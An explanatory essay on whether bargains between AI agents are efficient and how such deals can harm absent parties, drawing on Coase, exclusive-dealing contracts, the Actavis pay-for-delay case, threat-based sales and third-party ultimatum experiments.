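# Efficient bargains between AI systems and the people who are not party to them

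## What "efficient" means, and for whom

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own for a person or firm (its user), for example by making offers and signing deals. Researchers now test how well such agents bargain with one another, and they usually judge the results by efficiency, a standard from economics. Suppose two firms let their AI agents settle a contract for the disposal of factory waste. The firms are the *negotiators*, the parties whose consent the agreement needs. People who live near the dump are *absent parties*, whom the agreement affects but whose consent it does not need. Economists call any loss it causes them an *externality*, a gain or loss that falls on someone who is not party to an agreement.

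Externalities arise even in small settings. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI help in bargaining, three players trade chips. Each trade between two players changes what they hold, which expands or reduces the trades available to the third player, who had no say in it.

### Efficiency for a named group

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* for a group when no available alternative makes one member better off and no member worse off. Whether an outcome is efficient can depend on which group and which alternatives are considered, so both have to be specified. If two firms can share a gain of 20 between them, a split of 10 and 10 is Pareto efficient for the pair. So is a split of 19 and 1, because any change would leave one firm with less. A deal that gives each firm 9 and loses the other 2 to avoidable legal fees is not Pareto efficient.

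Economists also call an outcome efficient when it has the highest *total value*, meaning the gains of everyone affected minus their losses, measured in money. Unlike the Pareto definition, this one requires adding up gains and losses across people.

The argument that capable AI agents will reach efficient deals is simple. If some alternative would leave one side better off and the other no worse off, the first has a reason to propose it and the second has no reason to refuse, so competent bargainers keep going until no such alternative remains. This argument does not show that the deal is good for people outside the negotiation, because an absent party proposes nothing and her losses give the negotiators no reason to look further. For example, sellers who agree among themselves on a high price may reach a deal that is Pareto efficient for them, while their customers pay more.

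AI systems may not reach bargains that are efficient even for themselves. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a 2025 paper, notes the known result that when each party has private information, no decentralised procedure can guarantee both Pareto efficiency and incentive compatibility, the property that each party does best by being truthful. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that even arbitrarily capable agents may make incompatible demands, because they start from different prior beliefs or reason differently under limited computation.

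Current AI systems fall well short of efficient bargains. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents negotiated over several issues at once. They reached agreement 96.2% of the time, in about six turns on average, but only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto efficient. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. Dishonesty explains little of this, since the loss was 19.5% when the agents disclosed their interests honestly and 21.6% when they did so strategically. In about three-quarters of the deals, the agents missed the best result on an issue where the two sides' interests were compatible.

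*From Chats to Markets* (2026) distinguishes how efficient a deal is from how evenly it splits the gains. The study scaled the gains of a buyer and a seller to sum to 1 in an efficient deal, and counted a deal as efficient if they summed to nearly 1. For a deal to count as fair too, the product of the two gains had to be at least 0.20, which rules out splits more lopsided than about 72 to 28 when the gains sum to exactly 1. Claude reached an efficient deal in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but each reached a deal that was both efficient and fair in only about 8%. Better models may reach efficient deals more often without reaching fair ones more often, since a lopsided deal can still be efficient.

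### Coase's argument and its conditions

The best-known reason to hope that bargaining will also take care of outsiders comes from Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). His main example is a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops, which sell at $1 a ton. A herd of two destroys 3 tons a year and a herd of three destroys 6, so the third steer costs $3 in crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if its meat earns more than his other costs plus $3. If the law lets the cattle stray, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to keep two steers instead of three, and he forgoes that money if he keeps the third. The rule changes who pays whom, but the third steer costs him $3 either way, so he makes the same choice and the herd ends at the size that maximises the combined value of meat and crops.

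CORE Econ's *Solving the problem*, part of an economics textbook, shows how much the initial assignment of rights can affect who gains from an efficient bargain. Banana planters use a pesticide that pollutes the water on which fishermen depend. Without a bargain, the planters grow 80,000 tons, while the Pareto-efficient quantity for the two groups together is 38,000. If the planters have a right to pollute, the fishermen pay them to cut back to that quantity. If the fishermen have a right to clean water, the planters pay them for permission to grow that much. Output is the same either way, but the fishermen are far better off in the second case because the right determines what each side gets if talks fail. Coase was aware of this and put "questions of equity apart" when he said that only clear rights matter if bargaining is costless.

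His result, later known as the Coase theorem, depends on three conditions. First, the law must settle who may do what, because until then nobody has a right that they could sell. Second, bargaining must be free of *transaction costs*, the costs of finding the people to deal with and of negotiating, writing and enforcing a deal. Coase called that assumption very unrealistic and thought these costs were often high enough to stop deals that would otherwise go through. Third, everyone affected must be able to take part. Factory smoke may reach a vast number of people, and Coase accepted that government regulation might do better than the market in such cases, though he thought economists generally overrated regulation.

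CORE Econ illustrates the first condition with Teflon, which DuPont began making in West Virginia in the early 1950s with a chemical called PFOA. The chemical polluted the water of local farmers and residents, and for many years only DuPont knew anything about PFOA's effects. No law gave DuPont a right to use PFOA or residents a right to water without it, so the two sides had no legal rights to trade. A farmer sued in 1998 over the loss of his cattle. In 2017 DuPont settled more than 3,550 lawsuits for $671 million and denied any wrongdoing.

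Would AI agents help with the other two conditions? Part of the optimists' case, made in Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, is that they could remove the transaction costs that keep millions of people from dealing with one another. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a case in which easier bargaining would not be enough. In its model, each firm that automates harms the other firms through the product market. An AI agent that bargains for a worker with her own employer cannot address harm between employers. A pact among the firms would address that harm, but there are many firms, each gains by breaking the pact, and none can observe or verify how far a rival has automated. Better monitoring might reduce the last obstacle and make a pact enforceable, but getting every firm to sign would still be a problem.

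A further difficulty lies in the theorem itself. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, writes it out formally and finds that two common versions are false. One holds that the final outcome does not depend on who starts with what. If everybody wants a single object and has nothing else to trade, whoever starts with it keeps it. The other holds that people who trade in pairs always end at a Pareto-efficient outcome. Lü gives a counterexample with three people, each of whom holds one object and would rather have another:

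- The first holds x and would rather have y.
- The second holds z and would rather have x.
- The third holds y and would rather have z.

Sometimes no two of three people can make a swap that both want, but all three would welcome a three-way exchange. Lü can prove the Coase theorem only by assuming "ideal exchanges", in which any number of people make a joint deal whenever at least one of them gains and none loses, and concedes that the proof then looks almost tautological. Citing Coase to show that capable agents will reach efficient deals therefore comes close to assuming the conclusion.

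### Two firms and their bystanders

A made-up case shows how the two kinds of efficiency differ. Two firms can sign a deal that brings each of them 10 but harms a group of bystanders who have no say in it.

If the harm is 30, the firms gain 20 together and the bystanders lose 30, so total value falls by 10. If the bystanders can find the firms and bargain as one, they can offer 21 for a promise not to sign. Each firm then gets 10.5 instead of 10, and the bystanders lose 21 instead of 30. Any payment above 20 and below 30 would leave both firms and the bystanders better off than the deal would.

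If the harm is 12 instead, total value rises by 8. The bystanders would pay at most 12 to stop the deal and the firms would want at least 20, so the deal goes ahead and the bystanders still lose 12.

The next table also varies who holds the right. Under one rule the firms may sign without the bystanders' permission, and under the other they need it.

| Harm | Rule | Result | Each firm | Bystanders | Total value |
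|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Firms may sign; bystanders cannot bargain | Deal | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | Firms may sign; bystanders can bargain | No deal; bystanders pay 21 | +10.5 | −21 | 0 |
| 30 | Bystanders may forbid | No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | Firms may sign | Deal | +10 | −12 | +8 |
| 12 | Bystanders may forbid | Deal; firms pay 14 | +3 | +2 | +8 |

When everyone can bargain, the rule doesn't affect whether the firms sign, as Coase argued. It does change the bystanders' outcome, by 21 when the harm is 30 and by 14 when the harm is 12. The deal in the first row destroys value, and it goes ahead only because someone could not take part in the bargaining.

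If the harm is 12, the bystanders gain nothing from joining the negotiations unless they also have a right, because the most they would pay to stop the deal is 12 and the firms stand to gain 20. Whether they ought to have that right is a question of distribution, which neither kind of efficiency settles. Coase would add that preventing harm to the bystanders harms the firms, since forbidding the deal would spare the bystanders 12 and cost the firms 20.

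The payment of 21 also creates a bad incentive, because bystanders who will pay to stop a harm give firms a reason to threaten one. Two firms that would earn only 1 each from the harmful deal could still ask for nearly 30 to drop it. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might likewise enlarge his herd to extract a bigger payment, but treated this as a manoeuvre before the agreement that leaves the long-run result unchanged. He is right about the size of the herd, but the farmer still ends up poorer.

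### Why it changes so little to count everyone

Judging the firms' deal by whether it is Pareto efficient for everyone, including bystanders, does not repair the standard, though it seems like a natural fix. A short proof shows why.

We assume for now that the list of options is fixed and that no negotiator is ever indifferent between two of them. Then any option that is Pareto efficient for the negotiators is also Pareto efficient for everyone. Switching to another option must make at least one negotiator worse off, because otherwise every negotiator would be better off and the original option would not have been efficient for them. A switch that makes even one negotiator worse off is not a Pareto improvement, however many other people would gain.

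*Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* (2016) proves that an outcome that is Pareto efficient for any subgroup is also Pareto efficient for the larger group. Counting more people can therefore add efficient outcomes but never remove them. Suppose the deal harms bystanders by 30, for a net loss of 10, and the only alternative is no deal. Only the deal is Pareto efficient for the two firms, but both options are efficient once the bystanders count. The subgroup can even be a single agent. If one AI system gets the outcome it ranks above all others, that outcome is Pareto efficient for any group that includes the system, even one that also includes all of humanity, whatever it does to the humans.

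The exception is a tie: if all the negotiators are indifferent between two options, the absent parties' preferences can decide between them. Suppose the two firms could dump their waste at either of two sites and would each earn 10 either way, but the first site would harm the bystanders by 30 and the second by 5. Both choices are Pareto efficient for the firms, but only the second can be Pareto efficient for everyone. Engineers meet the same structure when they optimise a design for several goals at once. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the rule that a Pareto optimal solution remains Pareto optimal when the designer adds goals. Its argument concerns pairs of solutions in which each beats the other on some goal, so it doesn't cover solutions that tie on every original goal. An AI agent has no reason to look for the option that is better for outsiders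 unless it is instructed to break ties in their favour, and that instruction would spare them some harm without making its user worse off.

The first deal can stop being Pareto efficient when the list of options grows. On their own, the two firms can only sign or not sign. If the bystanders can bargain, they add a third option, in which they pay the firms 21 not to sign. All the parties, including the firms, prefer this to the deal, so the deal is no longer Pareto efficient for either group. The proof still holds because it applies to a fixed list of options. If the harm is 12, the bystanders would not pay enough for the firms to prefer not signing, so the deal remains efficient.

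Payments also link the two senses of efficiency. If people measure their gains in money and can pay one another freely, any outcome with less than the highest total value can be improved on, because those who gain from moving to a better one can compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. An outcome is then Pareto efficient for everyone exactly when it has the highest total value. Without payments, the two senses can differ. CORE Econ lists limited funds among the practical obstacles to bargaining, and here they are decisive. Bystanders who have only 15 between them cannot stop a deal that costs them 30, and people who are not yet born cannot pay anything.

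A series of deals can leave everyone worse off, even if both parties gain from each deal. *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (2026) studies goods that their owners can copy at no cost, in groups where each member loses when the others acquire more. When these losses are large enough, the starting position is already Pareto efficient, and a chain of trades between pairs can make every member worse off. Suppose three firms each own a different file, and a copy of another firm's file is worth 2 to the firm that receives it but causes a loss of 1.5 to each of the other two. When two firms swap copies, each gains 2 and loses 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5, while the third loses 3. Once all three pairs have swapped, each firm has gained 0.5 twice and lost 3 once, from the swap it was not part of, so it is down by 2.

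A stricter test, the core, allows only divisions that no subgroup could improve on by leaving and dealing among themselves. It protects people in proportion to what they could achieve without the others, so it gives little protection to those who could achieve nothing on their own.

### What negotiators can count on

Negotiators who agree voluntarily don't knowingly accept less than their *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if no deal is made. If the agreement is also Pareto efficient for them, none of them could do better without another doing worse. Efficiency alone doesn't guarantee each party at least its disagreement point. For example, a robbery that hands all of one firm's money to the other can be Pareto efficient for the pair.

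The benchmark in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* is the allocation of chips that gives the players the highest total value, with the separate constraint that no player ends with less than she started with. Both the total and the constraint cover only the players, which does no harm in a game that affects nobody else.

An absent party has neither assurance. One could give her the first by extending the constraint to require that the deal leave nobody worse off, including people who are not party to it. In the case with a harm of 12, the firms would owe the bystanders at least 12 and could keep up to 8. This rule doesn't reduce total value if the firms can find and pay the bystanders, but otherwise it forbids a deal with a net gain of 8.

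## Contracts between two firms that make outsiders pay

The two firms in the made-up case would have earned the same if no bystanders had been hurt. But some contracts are profitable only because they take something from an outsider. A well-known example in economics is a clause that makes a buyer pay for switching to another seller.

### A penalty that a newcomer pays

In *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton model a buyer who wants one unit of a good that only one seller, the incumbent, currently makes. Another firm, the entrant, may appear later with a lower cost. Before anyone knows that cost, the incumbent offers the buyer a contract that fixes a price and the damages she must pay if she buys elsewhere. The buyer and the incumbent negotiate without the entrant, which may not exist yet when they sign.

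The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* illustrate the model with a buyer who values the good at 1, an incumbent that can make it for 1/2, and an entrant whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose there is no contract. If the entrant's cost is below 1/2, it enters and the two sellers compete on price. The incumbent cannot go below its own cost, so the entrant wins the sale at 1/2. If the entrant's cost is above 1/2, it stays out and the incumbent charges 1, the most the buyer will pay. Each case has a probability of 1/2, so the expected gains are:

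- Buyer: 1/2 if the entrant comes and 0 if it doesn't, or 1/4 on average.
- Incumbent: 0 if the entrant comes and 1/2 if it doesn't, or 1/4 on average.
- Entrant: a margin that averages 1/4 when it enters, which happens half the time, so 1/8.

Now suppose the incumbent offers a price of 3/4 with damages of 1/2. A buyer who switches pays the damages plus the entrant's price, so the entrant can win her only by charging 1/4 or less. It does so when its cost is below 1/4, which has a probability of 1/4. The expected gains become:

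- Buyer: she pays 3/4 in total whether she switches or not, and keeps 1/4.
- Incumbent: damages of 1/2 one time in four and a margin of 1/4 the other three times, so 1/8 + 3/16 = 5/16.
- Entrant: a margin that averages 1/8 when it enters, which happens one time in four, so 1/32.

| | No contract | Contract | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 8/32 | 8/32 | 0 |
| Incumbent | 8/32 | 10/32 | +2/32 |
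| Entrant | 4/32 | 1/32 | −3/32 |
| Total value | 20/32 | 19/32 | −1/32 |

The buyer is as well off with the contract as without it, so she has no reason to refuse. The incumbent could give her a reason to accept by cutting the price and the damages by 1/32 each. The entrant would face the same terms, and the buyer and the incumbent would each be 1/32 better off than without a contract.

The incumbent gains only from entrants with costs below 1/4, who still make the sale but at a price of 1/4 instead of 1/2. The difference passes through the buyer to the incumbent. Total value falls because entrants with costs between 1/4 and 1/2 stay out, and the incumbent makes the good for 1/2 when they could have made it for 3/8 on average.

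The buyer and the incumbent together lose nothing from that waste. Without a contract, an entrant with a cost of 3/8 comes in, the buyer gains 1/2 and the incumbent gains nothing. With the contract, the entrant stays out, and the buyer and the incumbent gain 1/4 each. Their total is 1/2 either way, so the loss falls on the entrant.

Damages of 1/4 would fully compensate the incumbent for the margin it loses when the buyer leaves. They would do no harm, because the entrant could then charge 1/2 and would enter whenever it was the cheaper producer. The other 1/4 of the contract's damages works as a toll on the entrant. A higher toll raises more from each entrant but turns more of them away, and with these numbers 1/4 is the most profitable level. An AI agent instructed to maximise the incumbent's profit would find that figure by routine optimisation, without being told to exclude anyone.

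The waste disappears if the entrant can join a second negotiation. Suppose its cost turns out to be 3/8. The incumbent could accept damages of 5/16 instead of 1/2, and the entrant could charge the buyer 7/16. The buyer still pays 3/4 in total, the incumbent earns 5/16 instead of its usual 1/4, and the entrant earns 1/16 instead of nothing. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that allowing renegotiation is enough to eliminate Aghion and Bolton's result. The entrant in this example still has to share its cost advantage with the incumbent to enter.

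### When the penalty protects an investment

Defenders of such clauses usually argue that they protect investment. Suppose a supplier can spend 6 on tools that cut the cost of serving one buyer by 10 and have no other use. Once the supplier has the tools, the buyer can threaten to leave unless it gets half the saving. The supplier expects to recover only 5 of the 6 it would spend, so it doesn't buy the tools, even though they would save 4 more than they cost. A contract with a fixed price and damages if the buyer switches lets the supplier keep the saving, so it invests.

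This defence justifies damages only up to the supplier's loss when the buyer leaves. In Aghion and Bolton's model that loss is 1/4, and the rest of the damages do not protect the supplier against any loss.

Even damages that match the loss can encourage too much investment. Suppose there is an even chance that a cheaper seller will appear and the supplier's tools will stand idle. The tools' expected saving is then 5, which is less than their cost of 6. But if damages cover all the supplier's lost profit, it receives the full saving of 10 whether or not the tools are used, so it buys them.

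Spier and Whinston allowed for both investment and renegotiation and found that the harmful result returns if the entrant has market power, meaning that it can charge more than its cost, and if the parties can see the seller's costs but cannot prove them in court. The negotiators then set damages too high to extract the entrant's profit. If several equally cheap entrants competed their price down to cost, there would be no profit to extract, and the buyer and the incumbent would only hurt themselves by keeping them out. The defence is therefore most convincing when the investment has no use outside the relationship, the damages are no larger than the loss, and any cheaper rivals would compete hard with one another.

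How often these conditions hold is disputed. Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* that exclusive dealing can promote efficiency. Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley (2013) report in *Exclusive Dealing* that antitrust scholars have come to accept his basic ideas and added to his list of reasons, and have also taken up his challenge to explain how such contracts could do harm. Ramseyer and his coauthors find some of the resulting models plausible.

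One argument for leniency is that a buyer has to agree to the contract, and she won't give up access to a cheaper seller for less than it is worth to her. *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (2020) points out that this assumes each buyer's purchases alone are enough to bring the entrant in. Suppose a monopolist earns an extra 8 from each buyer if no entrant comes, and each buyer would save 10 if one did. With a single buyer, the monopolist would have to pay 10 to protect a gain of 8, so it doesn't offer the contract.

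If there are three buyers and an entrant needs two of them to cover its costs, the monopolist can pay two buyers 10 each to sign exclusive contracts. It then earns 8 from each of the three, or 24 in total, for an outlay of 20. The third buyer loses 10 without compensation, and the monopolist never needs her consent. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in 2000 that dividing the buyers in this way can be profitable.

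A monopolist may be able to get buyers to sign exclusive contracts for almost nothing. In a 1991 paper, Eric Rasmusen and colleagues showed that it can exploit the buyers' failure to coordinate, because a buyer who expects the others to sign gains nothing by holding out. AI agents could worsen this problem by making it easy for a seller to approach thousands of customers one by one, but they could also reduce it by making it easy for those customers to find one another and refuse together.

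*Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers* (Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser, 2017) studies breakup fees, which customers pay to leave a contract, in markets where no single buyer's choice determines whether a rival enters. In its model, an incumbent that expects a more efficient rival profitably uses the fees to shut it out, however large the rival's advantage. Banning the fees helps consumers, and it also raises total value unless the rival is only slightly more efficient than the incumbent.

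### Paying a rival to stay away

Sometimes an incumbent profits more by negotiating with its rival and paying it to stay out of the market, which leaves the customers as the outsiders.

Suppose a drug maker earns 100 as the only seller of a drug. If another company brings out a generic version, a cheaper copy with the same active ingredient, the original maker earns 40 and the generic maker earns 20. Both companies therefore gain if the original maker pays the generic maker between 20 and 60 to stay out of the market. At a payment of 40, the original maker ends with 60 and the generic maker with 40.

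The two firms together earn 100 instead of 60. The extra 40 comes from patients and whoever pays for their medicine, because the price stays high. They lose more than 40, since some patients will go without the drug at the higher price.

Competition law typically forbids a company from paying a potential competitor to stay out of its market. Patents complicate this, because the owner of a valid patent has a right to keep copies out. The main American ruling on such payments is the Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). It concerned AndroGel, a testosterone drug made by Solvay Pharmaceuticals, which obtained a patent on it in 2003.

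Under the 1984 Hatch-Waxman Act, a generic drug maker can win approval without repeating the original maker's costly trials. It can also challenge a patent by certifying that the patent is invalid or that its product does not infringe it, which often leads to a lawsuit. Actavis and Paddock did this, and Solvay sued them. Another company, Par, shared Paddock's legal costs in return for a share of Paddock's profits.

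The companies settled in 2006. Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until 31 August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and the others made similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay $12 million to Paddock, $60 million to Par and an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years to Actavis. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued in 2009. Two lower courts dismissed its case, the second reasoning that the settlement kept out no more competition than a valid patent would have.

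The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to three. Justice Breyer's majority opinion objected that nobody yet knew whether the patent was valid or whether the generic drugs infringed it. His example was a patent that earns its owner an extra $50 million a year and has ten years left. If a court strikes the patent down, the owner could lose $500 million, most of which would go to consumers through lower prices. If the owner instead pays the challenger to give up, the two firms share the $500 million and consumers keep paying the higher prices.

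The Court explained why the Hatch-Waxman Act makes such a payment less likely to attract other challengers who also want to be bought off. The first generic maker to challenge a patent gets 180 days in which no other generic maker may compete with it, a privilege that may be worth several hundred million dollars. Later challengers cannot get it, and if the patent owner sues them, they must also wait roughly 30 months before they can win approval. Paying off the first challenger therefore removes the one with the most to gain from contesting the patent.

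The majority thought that courts could judge these deals without trying the patent's validity, because a large payment that nothing else explains suggests that the owner doubts the patent would hold up. In the example with profits of 100, 40 and 20, a generic maker that receives 40 is better off than it would be if it won the lawsuit and entered the market. The Court noted signs that some patent owners pay challengers more than they could have earned by winning.

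The Court also pointed out that firms can settle without such payments by agreeing on an earlier date for the generic drug to enter. Suppose the profits of 100, 40 and 20 are yearly figures, the patent has ten years left, and the generic maker has an even chance of winning in court. If they fight, the original maker expects 700 over the ten years and the generic maker expects 100. If they agree on entry after five years, with no payment, they earn the same amounts and save their legal fees, and patients get five years of lower prices, which is what they could have expected on average from a trial. If the original maker can pay the generic maker, the firms can instead delay entry for the full ten years and share 1,000 instead of 800.

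The Court refused the FTC's request for a rule that presumes such payments to be illegal. The FTC must instead prove each case under the rule of reason, in which a court weighs the harm to competition against any justification. The size of the payment matters, as does its relation to the legal costs saved and to any services the generic maker provides in return. The Court did not decide whether Solvay's settlement was illegal and sent the case back to the lower courts.

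Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, argued that a patent exists to let its owner exclude competitors, and that Solvay had merely paid its rivals to respect its patent. He added that a patent's validity is always uncertain before trial, that the deal let the generic makers enter the market five years early, and that the ruling would discourage firms from settling. His argument is strongest when a payment only matches the legal costs saved, and the majority accepted that such payments can be lawful.

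Large payments are harder to defend, for a reason related to Coase's first condition, that the law must settle who may do what before anyone bargains. A trial would have decided whether Solvay had the right to exclude its rivals. The settlement let the companies divide the proceeds of that right before anyone knew whether it existed. Patients would have gained if the right did not exist, but they had no say in the settlement.

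Patients had some protection because a public agency could sue over the deal. Companies that settle such patent disputes must report the terms to the FTC and the Department of Justice, but the terms do not always show what a payment is for. Solvay and the generic makers described the money as fees for services, such as promoting AndroGel to urologists, while the FTC claimed the services had little value. AI agents that bargain over dozens of terms at once would have many more places to put such a payment.

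### Collecting money from those who do not buy

Patients could not pay the generic maker to enter the market. Outsiders who can pay are also at risk, because their willingness to pay gives others a reason to threaten them. A seller can design a sale around such threats.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, studied sales in which each potential buyer values owning the object and suffers a loss if somebody else gets it. The loss may depend on who that is, and no buyer can avoid it by refusing to take part.

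Suppose either of two hostile countries could buy a weapon. It is worth 10 to the country that gets it and harms the other by 30, so a sale would reduce total value by 20. In an ordinary sale, each country would pay up to 40, the 10 it would gain plus the 30 it would avoid losing.

The seller can earn more by selling nothing. It asks each country for slightly less than 30 and promises to keep the weapon if both pay. If one country refuses, the seller gives the weapon to the other. Each country would rather pay slightly less than 30 than lose 30, whatever it expects the other to do, so both pay and the seller collects almost 60.

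The outcome is Pareto efficient, since no sale that would destroy value takes place. Yet each country is almost as badly off as if its enemy had bought the weapon, and both would be better off if the seller had never existed. In general, Jehiel and colleagues show that when the buyers' total losses from any sale exceed the object's value to whoever gets it, the seller does best to keep it and charge each buyer what they call his "worst fear".

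The two countries could agree to boycott the seller, and neither would pay anything. But the boycott would collapse, because either country could return alone and buy the weapon for slightly less than the 10 it is worth. If buyers can pay one another, they can usually find a pact that makes them all better off. But if the seller anticipates that pact, it can design a sale that tempts some members to break the pact.

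The paper's motivating example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. One estimate put the cost of keeping a working arsenal at more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia did not want the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began to dismantle its weapons. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of its debts.

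These payments resemble those in the model but are not a test of it, because part of the money covered the real cost of dismantling the weapons. The authors claim only that their argument adds an economic element to Ukraine's strategy.

They also worked out an example in which buyers have private information. Two buyers each value an object at between 0 and 1, and each would lose between 0 and 1 if the other owned it. All values in these ranges are equally likely. The most profitable procedure charges every buyer at least 3/8, even one whose value is so low that he has no chance of getting the object. The seller expects to earn about 1.11, more than the object could be worth to anyone. Without the losses, the most the seller could expect is about 0.42.

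With private information, the outcome may no longer be efficient. In this example, the seller sells only to a buyer who values the object at more than 3/4, regardless of how much harm that buyer would do. A buyer who values it at 0.8 and would cause a loss of 0.95 can get it, while one who values it at 0.6 and would cause a loss of only 0.1 cannot.

Jehiel and colleagues say that the seller's ability to collect depends crucially on its threats. The seller must be able to commit to these threats, even though it would rather not carry some of them out when the time came. AI agents might make the threats more credible than people can, for example if the seller used software whose code the buyers could inspect and nobody could change during the sale.

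### Swaps in which everyone is an outsider in turn

In all these cases some parties gain at the expense of others, whereas no one gained from the chain of file swaps between three firms. *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (Yang and Kandasamy, March 2026) develops the model behind that chain. Its examples include pharmaceutical companies that share research data and firms that license patents to one another.

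In the model, each agent's utility is the number of goods it holds minus a penalty for each good its rivals hold. The penalty is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the agent and that rival compete. When two agents swap copies of their goods, each gains 1 for the copy it receives and loses the penalty for the copy the other receives, so a swap always benefits both. Every other agent incurs a penalty for both copies.

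The paper's example has three agents, each with a different good, and a penalty of 0.9 between every pair. Each agent starts at 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. The table shows the three possible swaps one at a time.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| After A and B swap | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| After A and C swap | −0.6 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| After B and C swap | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

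With each swap, the two agents that make it gain 0.1 and the third loses 1.8. All three end up worse off, but no pair would stop earlier, because two agents can still gain by swapping until all three hold everything.

Yang and Kandasamy prove that the starting position is Pareto efficient whenever each agent's penalties add up to 1 or more and nobody begins with all the goods. They consider the agent that receives the fewest new goods. Each rival receives at least as many, so the penalties reduce this agent's payoff by at least as much as its own new goods raise it. This agent therefore never gains, and it loses if any rival receives more. In the example, the penalties add up to 1.8.

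If competition is weaker, sharing can help everyone. With three agents and a penalty of 0.4, each starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.6 after all the swaps.

In one proposed procedure, a planner suggests swaps and the agents accept or reject them. The procedure guarantees that an agent does at least as well by joining as it would by staying out while the others trade, but the agent may still end up worse off than it was at the start. To prevent that, the planner would sometimes have to withhold a swap between two agents to protect a third, and the two could then make the swap privately. The guarantee has the same weakness as the choice facing the two countries, which were better off paying than refusing only because refusing had become so much worse.

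Leaving with a smaller group doesn't solve the problem either. With four agents and a penalty of 0.9, each starts at −1.7 and ends at −6.8 if everyone shares everything. If three of them left and traded only among themselves, each would get −3.3. Two of those three would then do better by trading only with each other, at −1.6 each, and any of them could gain by trading again with an agent left outside.

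The model includes only the effects on the parties that trade. Companies that pool data on new drugs may lose some of their advantage over one another, but patients could get better treatments sooner. A planner who stopped the data sharing to protect the companies would be leaving patients' interests out of the decision.

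## Experiments in which a silent person or the next group bears the deal

The models so far assume that negotiators care only about their own gains. But people sometimes give up money to help a stranger, and negotiators who did so might avoid harming an absent party even if no law required it and she paid them nothing. Economists have studied this in laboratories with small deals that affect either a person who has no say or a group whose turn comes later.

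### A third player who cannot refuse

Much of this work builds on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse small ones. *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) cites an American experiment with $10 at stake in which responders refused 28% of positive offers, and at least half of the offers of 30% or less.

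Güth and van Damme (1998), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, added a third player who neither proposes nor responds but receives a share. They recruited 216 students at the University of Tilburg. The proposer divided 120 points, which were exchanged for cash at the end, and had to give each of the other two players at least 5. If the responder refused, all three got nothing.

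The researchers also varied what the responder knew when he answered. The table shows roughly what each player received with practice, and how many offers responders refused in the groups that played all three versions.

| What the responder saw | Responder's share | Silent player's share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three shares | About 40 | About 10 | 1 of 108 |
| Only his own share | About 40 | Close to 5 | 3 of 108 |
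| Only the silent player's share | Very little | About 10 or more | 18 of 108 |

When the responder could see the whole division, the proposer kept about 70% of the points and the silent player got about 8%. When the responder could see only his own share, proposers cut the silent player's share almost to the minimum. Güth and van Damme could not attribute any refusal to the silent player's low share.

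That last finding is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds, because a refusal took away even the few points she had. A responder who cared about her therefore had little reason to refuse on her behalf. The proposers' behaviour is better evidence, because they could have given her more and chose not to.

When the responder saw only the silent player's share, proposers gave that player more and the responder almost nothing. They seem to have used her share to look generous. Responders refused some offers that gave her little, apparently reading them as a sign of greed, and some that gave her a lot, apparently reading them as a pretence. Güth and van Damme conclude that fairness works as a social norm only where others can check whether people comply. Partial disclosure may therefore do little good. If two firms had to publish only what their deal does for the public, they could improve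 that term and hide the cost in the terms they don't publish.

### A prize or a penalty for the silent player

Kagel and Wolfe changed the game by choosing the responder at random after the offer and by giving the silent player a consolation prize if the responder refused. Each proposer divided $15 with two other players. After a refusal, the proposer and responder got nothing, and the silent player got $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. Each session had 27 or 30 people, most of them students in Pittsburgh. They played ten rounds and were paid for one round picked at random.

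In the session without a prize, proposers offered the other two players an average of about $4.16 each, or 28% of the money. Across all sessions, 71% of offers gave the two equal amounts. A proposer could not win the responder's consent by shifting money from the silent player, because she did not yet know which player would be the responder. The two experiments differ in country, stakes and procedure, so assigning the roles by lot may not explain the whole gap between 28% and 8%. But when the proposer made the offer, the player who ended up silent still had a chance of holding the veto, unlike the silent player in Güth and van Damme's experiment.

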